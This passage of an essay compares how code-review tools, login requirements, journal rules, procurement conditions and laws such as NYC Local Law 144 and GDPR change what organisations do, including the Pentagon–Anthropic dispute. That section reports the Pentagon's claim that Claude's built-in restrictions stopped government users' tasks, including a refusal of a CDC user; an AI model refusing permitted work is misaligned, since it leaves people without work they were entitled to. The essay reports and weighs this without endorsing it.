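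The team then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, where other engineers must accept the change before it joins the main code. Infer posted comments on the faulty lines in the tool that the developer and reviewers were already using to discuss the code. Developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. A slide from Peter O'Hearn's talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* dates this "stark lesson" to 2014.

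The first sample was small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Even if developers had fixed two of 20 assigned problems, the true fix rate for such reports would probably have been below about a third.

Facebook's developers were not surprised, and gave two reasons. The first was context switching. A developer who gets a report about another part of the app has to put the current problem aside and work out how that code behaves, whereas during review the developer is already thinking about the code in question. The second was that a report about an old bug may not be relevant to the person who gets it, since whoever caused the bug may have left the company and the recipient may no longer work on anything related to it. A comment on a new change usually reaches the person who has just written it.

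Developers could almost certainly ignore Infer's comments, although none of the accounts states this outright. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues) explains that reviewers required a change to pass all its automatic tests, but describes Infer's results only as comments. *RacerD: Compositional Static Race Detection* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) covers a later addition to Infer that looks for errors caused when two parts of a program use the same data at once. Developers fixed only half of the problems it reported before committing the change, which would have been impossible if each report had blocked the change. A reviewer could still have refused to accept a change until its author dealt with a comment, so developers probably felt some pressure from colleagues.

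The 70% rate may be close to the most that such comments can achieve. Blackshear and colleagues mention another check that in theory never raises a false alarm, and developers also immediately fixed only 70% of the problems it reported. Sometimes they planned to fix the problem in a later change, or its cause was in another team's code.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the two groups of bugs were different. During review, Infer normally reported only problems that the new change had introduced, while the nightly list covered the whole app. Old code has already been tested and used, so its remaining bugs tend to matter less, and changing it might break something that works. Developers at Google considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program to be real, compared with 21% of those flagged in code they had already checked in. Some of Infer's improvement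 therefore probably came from reporting newer bugs. Facebook could have measured how much by sending developers the new bugs in a list the next morning.

A list of warnings can also work if reading it is part of somebody's normal work, which it wasn't for the developers who received Infer's nightly list. Facebook's security engineers look for existing vulnerabilities on a dashboard of warnings from Zoncolan, another static analysis tool, and ask the product teams to fix them. In six months this led to action on 122 severe problems, compared with 211 that Zoncolan caught during code review, where a security engineer could block the change.

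### Google's warnings and errors

Moving a check into code review doesn't always work. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts at Google to use a bug finder called FindBugs. The first, in 2006, was a nightly scan with a dashboard that engineers rarely used. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed.

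The FindBugs team then put the tool's warnings into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Engineers lost confidence in the warnings because too many seemed wrong or unimportant. Each person could also hide warnings, so colleagues saw different results. Google dropped the integration in 2011. A later system that also comments during code review has lasted. Google expects developers to find at least 90% of a check's comments worth acting on, and it disables checks whose owners don't respond to complaints.

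Google's experience with compilers, which turn code into programs that can run, comes closest to isolating the effect of compulsion. A compiler can print a warning and carry on, or report an error and stop. Both appear at the same point in a developer's work, but only the error has to be fixed. Google repeatedly found that developers ignored warnings, so it set its Java and C++ compilers to show only errors. It moved less certain problems to code review or stopped showing them. Google doesn't say what share of the warnings developers had fixed.

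### GitHub's login requirement

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to take over an account. GitHub offered it as an option for years. In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that about 16.5% of active users had turned it on and announced that everyone who contributed code would have to use it by the end of 2023.

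GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) describes how this would work. GitHub would select groups of users whose accounts could do the most damage if stolen, such as people who had published software packages or contributed to important projects. They would get about 45 days' notice by email, with reminders at the top of the site. After the deadline, they could postpone the request once a day for up to a week, then would lose access to GitHub's features until they complied. This works like an approval gate, except that software makes the decision.

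GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. The difference between this figure and the earlier 16.5% doesn't measure the requirement's effect, because the 16.5% is a share of all active users, including people who contribute no code. The 95% covers only the contributors whom GitHub selected and notified, and GitHub's announcement doesn't give the number who already had 2FA.

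GitHub also reports that 2FA adoption rose by 54% among all active contributors, a group that includes people who only commented on somebody else's project and so never qualified for the requirement. This is a better guide to the effect on the whole site, but GitHub gives no starting level. If 16.5% of these contributors had 2FA at the start, and the 54% is a relative increase, the new level was

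16.5% × 1.54 ≈ 25%.

If 40% of active contributors had 2FA at the start, about 62% had it afterward. Even then, more than a third still didn't have it. Nearly everyone who received the requirement seems to have complied, but many of the site's contributors never received it.

The 95% adoption rate is still high, and the threat of losing access probably explains most of it. But GitHub also sent reminders and made 2FA easier to set up, so the improvement reflects all three changes. GitHub could have isolated the effect of the threat by sending some users the same reminders without it.

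*What Johnny thinks about using two-factor authentication on GitHub* (Kruzikova, Suchanek and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 open-source developers, only 51% of whom knew about GitHub's plan to require two-factor authentication (2FA). The others could learn about it from a banner on a site they already used, so the requirement didn't depend on developers following the news. 68% of respondents said they had 2FA turned on, far more than GitHub's figure of 16.5%, presumably because people who answer a survey about login security are not typical users.

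The number of enrolments is a weak measure of how good the protection is. GitHub still allows codes by text message, which are less secure than most alternatives, though their share fell by almost 25% between early 2023 and early 2024. GitHub also asked people to check their set-up after 28 days, and reports that this helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost login method.

Attackers could also bypass the check. In 2022, GitHub began requiring 2FA from the maintainers of the most widely used packages on npm, its registry of JavaScript software. But npm also accepted access tokens that bypass 2FA, so that automated systems could publish. In September 2025, a self-replicating worm spread through compromised maintainer accounts, and GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company had meant to let a safer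 way of publishing "grow organically". After the attack, it planned to restrict the other ways of publishing. According to *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), by August 2026 npm no longer let tokens bypass 2FA for actions such as managing accounts, but still let them do so for publishing software.

### The medical journals' registration rule

Researchers who run a clinical trial can measure many outcomes and then publish only the favorable ones. If they have to register the trial in a public database before enrolling anybody, readers can check what they planned to measure. A US law required registration for some trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that between May and July 2004, drug companies registered only 66% of the trials they were required to, compared with 95% for the National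 Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider only registered trials. From 1 July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling their first participant, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. The editors had no legal power over researchers, but they controlled publication in journals where researchers badly wanted to publish.

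Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted what happened in the largest registry:

| Trials on the registry | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| **All studies** | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| **Treatment trials from US federal agencies** | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| **Treatment trials from companies** | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| **Treatment trials from universities, foundations and others** | 273 | 4,825 |

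Registrations rose sharply in the weeks around the September deadline, so it is hard to attribute the increase to anything but the journals' rule, which had no legal force. Companies also registered many trials that the US law did not cover. The number of registered company studies outside the Food and Drug Administration's system for testing new drugs rose from 77 to 1,348.

Part of the increase was a backlog, since the September deadline applied to trials already under way. Japan's registry had a similar peak and then received fewer than 40 registrations a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. By contrast, ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* reports that the American registry was receiving more than 200 new trials a week in April 2007, compared with an average of roughly 50 a week between its launch in 2000 and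 May 2005.

The quality of the new records was mixed. Companies left the primary outcome blank for 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered between the two dates. The registry did not require this field, although it is the one readers most need to catch selective reporting. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues also read 657 of the completed entries from the ten largest drug companies and judged 17% of them vague.

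Records did improve in one respect. In May, 91% of Merck's drug-trial records used a phrase like "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. By October, fewer than 1% did, even though the registry still accepted such phrases.

Two decades later, the timing requirement is the hardest part of the rule to enforce. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined 176 trials, submitted between 2019 and 2021, that had not been properly registered. Of these, 146 had been registered late, a median of 193 days after the first participant enrolled. By then, researchers may already have seen some results, so a late entry can satisfy a careless editor without preventing selective reporting.

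Researchers could also turn to other journals, which published nearly all of the 155 trials that eventually appeared in print. Of those 155, 96 were in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only 24 of the published papers acknowledged the problem. *The BMJ* had also begun asking authors whether they had registered in advance, and of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 incorrectly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, but an editor who relied on the answer would have missed most of the violations.

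These 176 trials are the failures that one journal's editors noticed, so they don't show how common late registration is. Blanco and colleagues cite a review in which the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013, and later studies that found shares of 59% in rheumatology and 69% in Switzerland. The rule seems to have got researchers to register trials, but most didn't do so on time until years later. One would expect this delay, because the rule requires registration before a trial starts but journals check only after it ends.

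### Impact statements at an AI conference

AI conferences can also impose requirements on researchers. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required each paper to include a statement about its broader impact. In 2021, it replaced the statement with a checklist that also covers reproducibility, meaning whether others could repeat the work. Authors must complete the checklist, but they can answer "no" to a question if they explain why.

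The number of statements is weak evidence of such a rule's effect, because almost any text satisfies the rule, including the two stock sentences that one researcher in Baldwin and colleagues' survey admitted reusing. A conference can easily reject a paper with no checklist, but it is much harder for a reviewer to tell whether the authors thought seriously about how people might misuse their work.

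### Separating placement from compulsion

The cases fit into four combinations:

| | People can ignore it | People cannot proceed without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the normal workflow** | Infer's nightly list: almost nothing fixed. FindBugs week: 16% of reviewed warnings fixed | **Little evidence.** Trial registration comes closest: many more registrations, but often late |
| **Inside the normal workflow** | Infer's review comments: over 70% fixed. Google's compiler warnings: ignored, no figures | GitHub's 2FA requirement: nearly 95% enrolled. Google's compiler errors: no figures |

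The difference between Infer's two results is the best estimate of the effect of placement without compulsion, although it is probably too high because the bugs also differed. The table can't show how much compulsion adds. Subtracting Infer's 70% from GitHub's 95% wouldn't measure this, since fixing a bug and setting up a login are different tasks. Google's compilers provide the right comparison, but without numbers. None of these cases involves an organisation taking a compulsory check that people met late and moving it to the moment of decision. Research ethics committees could provide such a case by refusing to let a trial start until its researchers had registered it.

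These comparisons were not randomised. Facebook moved Infer because the first attempt had failed, and GitHub chose the accounts it most wanted to protect. Most of the figures also come from organisations with an interest in the result. Infer's developers reported its success, GitHub reported its own, and Zarin and colleagues worked for the library that runs the trial registry. They had little reason to invent their numbers, but companies are less likely to write about changes that made no difference, which makes Google's account of its failures more convincing.

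The tasks were also unusually easy to check. Software can detect whether an account has 2FA, and a registry can detect a blank field. Compliance looked worse where checking required judgement, as with vague trial outcomes, or where an editor had to compare dates. Google lets a check stop a build only if it never stops correct code, and few tests of whether an AI model is safe could meet that standard. A company that requires its models to pass such a test before launch will sometimes delay a harmless one, unless it lets somebody overrule the test. That person may be under pressure to launch.

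## Procurement conditions

A manager under pressure to launch may overrule a failed test, but a customer has less reason to. The customer gains nothing from the early release of a product it can't use, and it can refuse to pay. Governments buy a lot of software, so they can make demands of suppliers without first passing a law that covers all products.

### How a buyer's requirement reaches an engineer

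Suppose a government department wants to buy a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and works with screen readers, programs that read a page aloud to blind people. The department puts the screen reader requirement in its tender, the document that invites companies to bid. Each bidder fills in a questionnaire or signs an attestation, a formal statement that it meets the requirement. The department picks a supplier and repeats the requirement in the contract. The supplier then gives an engineer the work of meeting it, such as giving every button a label that a screen reader can find. Finally, the department runs an acceptance test, in which a blind person tries to use the chatbot, and rejects the chatbot if it fails.

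Engineers may not hear about the procurement conditions until after the contract is signed, if at all. A sales or compliance team can complete the questionnaire by copying last year's answers. If the department never tests the chatbot, a developer can win the contract with wrong answers as easily as with right ones, and the requirement only adds paperwork.

In an invented example, the contract would bring the supplier a profit of $1 million before the $500,000 cost of making the chatbot accessible. If the department always tests, the supplier makes $500,000 by complying and nothing by cheating. If the chance of a test is only one in four, cheating brings in 0.75 × $1 million = $750,000 on average. Without the risk of a fine or damage to its reputation, the supplier makes more by complying only if the chance of a test is above 50%.

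### Accessible technology for the US government

The longest-running case is Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that disabled people can use. Congress gave it its present form in 1998. The legal duty falls on agencies, and it reaches suppliers through their contracts. A supplier usually documents its product in an accessibility conformance report, which states whether the product supports each technical standard fully, partly or not at all. Suppliers can write these reports themselves.

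The General Services Administration's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* shows how well agencies follow up. The agency, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked 60 agencies how often they carried out each step:

| Step in a purchase | Almost always | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| **Consider accessibility in market research** | 38% | 20% |
| **Put all the requirements in the tender** | 48% | 15% |
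| **Consider accessibility when evaluating bids** | 42% | 25% |
| **Put compliance clauses in the contract** | 38% | 28% |
| **Raise failures with the supplier** | 45% | 20% |
| **Check what the supplier delivers** | 30% | 27% |

Agencies are therefore better at asking for accessibility than at checking for it. They also told the General Services Administration that suppliers' conformance reports were inconsistent or unreliable, which makes the missing checks more serious. Even the agencies that do check seldom involve disabled users, and only 15% test software with them before deploying it.

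Compliance is poor for a rule this old. Of the public web pages that agencies reported as their most viewed, 37% fully met the standards. Agencies had tested only about 5% of their software in the past year, and 47% of what they tested fully conformed. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) describes purchasing practices as stronger but says the government still falls short of its legal obligations.

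Agencies with better purchasing practices did not have noticeably more accessible technology. This is weaker evidence against procurement conditions than it seems. Agencies' own staff write many of the web pages and documents in the assessment, and supplier contracts don't control whether staff add descriptions to pictures. A better study would look only at products that agencies had bought.

Agencies with more systematic ways of testing and fixing their technology reported better results, though part of that link comes from the scoring. Some agencies that lacked the resources to test received a zero for accessibility, regardless of how accessible their technology was. Agencies that tested a broad share of their technology tended to report lower conformance than those that tested a narrow share, so a high figure may only mean that an agency checked very little. The answers are also self-reported,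 and the General Services Administration warns against comparing them with earlier years because the questions and the respondents changed.

Suppliers can also win contracts without meeting the standards, because an agency may buy the product that comes closest if none on the market fully conforms. Eight agencies reported 979 current exceptions of this kind, and about half of all agencies had no system for tracking them. The rule therefore puts little pressure on a supplier whose competitors' products are equally inaccessible.

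Agencies themselves faced little scrutiny for years. According to Government Executive (2025), the Justice Department went more than a decade without issuing the compliance report that Congress required. Congress gave the job to the General Services Administration in 2022.

Websites in general are less accessible than the federal results might suggest. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. In 2025 its software found accessibility failures on 94.8% of them, and automated scans miss many problems. WebAIM has repeatedly found fewer errors on government home pages than on the average home page. Section 508 may be part of the reason, but government pages also carry fewer advertisements, and other disability laws apply to many public bodies.

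Webmasters' accounts suggest that clients matter. In 2004 Jonathan Lazar and colleagues published a survey of 175 webmasters, most of whom supported accessibility in principle. Respondents blamed inaccessible sites on a lack of time, training and support from managers and clients, along with poor tools and confusing guidelines. A contract clause requiring accessibility can secure the client's support and perhaps the manager's, but webmasters would still need to learn how to do the work.

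### The secure-software attestation

A buyer can see whether a finished product is accessible, but it is much harder to see whether the supplier developed its software securely. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update that thousands of organisations installed, including US government agencies. A presidential order of May 2021 led to a rule requiring agencies to collect a signed attestation of secure development from companies whose software they used.

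The US government released the final version of the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), from its cybersecurity agency CISA, in March of that year. Suppliers had to attest that they followed certain practices from the Secure Software Development Framework, a voluntary guide by the US standards agency NIST. These included protecting the systems on which they built software, tracking code from other companies and checking for vulnerabilities.

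The main check was the threat of punishment for lying. JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers* explains that false statements could bring criminal liability, and that suppliers would have to submit a new form after major changes to their software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* explains that the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign. This gave a senior person a reason to ask engineers whether the statements were true. But agencies did not have to inspect the supplier's development process, and they couldn't tell from a signature whether the signer had checked with the engineers.

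The requirement never became a standard clause in federal contracts. Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?* notes that officials addressed the rules to agencies and left the contract language to a later regulation. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration dropped the plan for that regulation, and many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

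On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office ended the requirement. Its director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and argued that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's software components on request.

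Steve Lipner, who runs the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the full framework already. His group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices. If he is right, the form placed little burden on careful suppliers and changed little about how they worked. Its value would have come from changing how less careful suppliers worked, but they were also the most likely to sign without checking. The form was in use for less than two years, and neither Vought nor Lipner provides data on whether software became more secure.

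### Rules for buying AI

Governments have since written purchasing rules specifically for AI, though most of them tell officials what to do and reach developers indirectly.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI. In one, it told agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, before using them, and to assess their likely effects. The other covered purchasing, and its requirements included contract terms that stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. In a third memorandum, in December 2025, the office told agencies to require that the language models they buy be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

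The data rule gives a supplier's engineers a specific task, which is to keep one customer's data out of a training set. Neutrality is much harder to test, and a supplier can provide a model card without changing the model. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how far agencies have followed the memoranda, since most of the evidence would be in individual contracts and test results.

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire, before using a new automated system to make decisions about people or help officials make them. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, so engineers have to design for that. But departments score their own systems. By late 2025 they had published only a few dozen assessments, while the government's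 first public register of AI listed more than 400 systems. Many of those systems didn't need an assessment because they are research projects or office tools, so the gap doesn't measure how many departments broke the rule.

Since February 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record explaining each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records were public by January 2025. A department that is late with a record can still use the tool, so the supplier loses nothing. The result might be different if officials had to publish the record before they could pay the supplier.

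### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Buyers sometimes want fewer safeguards. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic remove restrictions on its Claude models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic adapted Claude for US defence and intelligence agencies, which had used it since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful use, but the monitoring in Claude Gov, the version for national security work, can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see its results. The terms for Pentagon users also allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

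In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

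Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, which is why the dispute went to two courts.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its officials said that Anthropic had wanted them to call for permission, in real time, for any exception to the restrictions, which would have been an approval gate run by the supplier. They also said that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, and that they could no longer trust the company not to secretly alter its models.

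Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. The company said it had no objection to the operation, couldn't access or change a model after delivering it, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said in May that the government could simply decline to buy the model.

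The courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
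|---|---|---|
| **Risk the law covers** | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| **Whether Claude was a risk** | No more than any other "black box" model, as the government conceded | Yes, because built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users |
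| **Whether the process was fair** | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |

The difference in the laws explains part of this, since "any person" describes an American company more easily than "an adversary" does. The judges also read the same events differently. In one example, Claude refused a user at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Lin noted that the agency's staff had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because a senior official told Anthropic by email after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon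 had "ample support" for its view and that the president and the secretary should decide how to balance the risks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Anthropic remained shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain despite its win in California. Congress may settle the matter for future cases, as *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill contained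 language to stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose a different supplier. Under an ordinary procurement condition, a buyer does just that when a supplier refuses its terms, which would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year under the 2025 agreement. Anthropic estimated that the designation and the wider ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even at $2 billion, the penalty for refusing would have been 20 times as large. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

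Anthropic kept the two restrictions anyway, which is hard to explain by revenue alone. It may have expected to win in court, or feared losing staff and other customers if it gave in. Its leaders may also have meant what they said about the company's purpose. But a buyer with several suppliers can get the product it wants without persuading any one of them. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

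### When buyers have enough power

A procurement condition affects only companies that want the contract. Developers that sell mainly to consumers or give their models away can ignore it. Among companies that want the contract, the condition's influence depends on how much money is at stake compared with the cost of complying. A small firm that gets half its revenue from one ministry will probably comply, while a frontier developer with customers worldwide can more easily decline, unless the government also threatens its other business.

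Buyers can increase their power by asking for the same thing. Suppose an accessibility improvement costs $500,000 and each of ten cities offers a contract with a profit of $100,000. No single contract would justify the work, but together they offer $1 million in profit. If the cities' requirements differed slightly, the supplier might have to do some of the work ten times. Common requirements can also help people who never signed a contract, because a supplier with one version of its product will usually improve it for everyone. A supplier can instead make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

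Private customers can change what developers do without any formal rule. Practitioners have told interviewers that customer demand won them resources for explainability work, which helps people understand why a model produced a particular result. A team may be able to persuade its managers by pointing to a sale when an ethical principle hasn't worked. Few practitioners seem to hear about AI ethics from customers, though. In the survey by Pant and colleagues, customer complaints were a much less common reason for being aware of it than workplace rules.

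Customers also ask for what they themselves need. A bank that buys a lending model may want explanations so that its staff can defend their decisions to a regulator. Loan applicants might want something else, such as a way to correct a mistake, but they aren't buying the model.

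## Laws that bind without prior approval

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is meant to protect job applicants whom employers screen with software. Employers don't need permission to use a hiring tool, but the city can fine those that skip the audit. Few employers have visibly complied, and it is hard to tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

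### New York City's law on hiring tools

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and plays a large enough part in the employer's decision. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor to check it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates in the city about it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Auditors compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes the 0.7 can keep using the tool under that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

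For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In autumn 2023 the students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Leaving out employers with no open jobs in the city made little difference.

The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, so these figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use a hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might have an audit it didn't want anyone to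 see. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. One lawyer told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out of it by deciding that the law doesn't apply", and 23 of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers probably knew about the law and chose not to publish an audit. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If the city counted one violation a day, withholding the audit would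 cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and losing a lawsuit could cost far more.

The law also puts its duties on employers, most of whom lease their tools from other companies. An engineer who builds a hiring tool may hear of the law only if a customer asks for audit data. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The law changed how that company hires, but it may not have changed the tool.

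### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. By September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Applicants rejected by a tool may not know the employer used one, so the lack of complaints isn't very reassuring.

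In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

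The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Because all of these companies had published something, the review could reveal little about the many employers that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had understood that the department could not investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it could and rarely did.

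The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very convincing because it had hardly looked. It blamed limited resources and fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect stricter enforcement, but an employer that has posted nothing still has little reason to worry.

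### How data protection law got inside companies

GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also lets most products launch without a regulator's approval. But it covers almost any use of personal data, so a company with European customers can't easily decide it is exempt. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

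GDPR also requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to top management and can't be dismissed for doing the job. A company must assess the risks before using data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. An engineer may learn about the law from the officer, or from a form that the team has to complete before a launch. Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit by an outside auditor, but doesn't require the company to appoint a similar officer.

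There is decent evidence that GDPR changed what companies do with data, as well as the code that open-source developers label "GDPR". Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than they would have without it. Firms can store less data without protecting it better, but it is hard to reduce storage through paperwork alone.

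Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google Play to exit and halved the number of new apps. Some of the lost apps may have been invasive or barely used, but the estimates still suggest that developers responded to the law.

Other changes were temporary or superficial. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising companies, by about 15% just after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the number had recovered, perhaps because there were far fewer fines than feared. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) examined the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from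 European law, and many made it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it.

GDPR has also changed a frontier developer's product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without asking Italy's data protection authority. At the end of March 2023 the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI needed the authority's agreement to restore the service, which it did about four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that Europeans could use to object to the use of their data in training.

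GDPR and Local Law 144 differ in scope, fines and staffing requirements, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most. Large fines also didn't prevent symbolic compliance. They seem to have worked best when a company could reduce its risk by holding less data, and worst when it could add a pop-up and carry on as before.

### Laws for frontier developers

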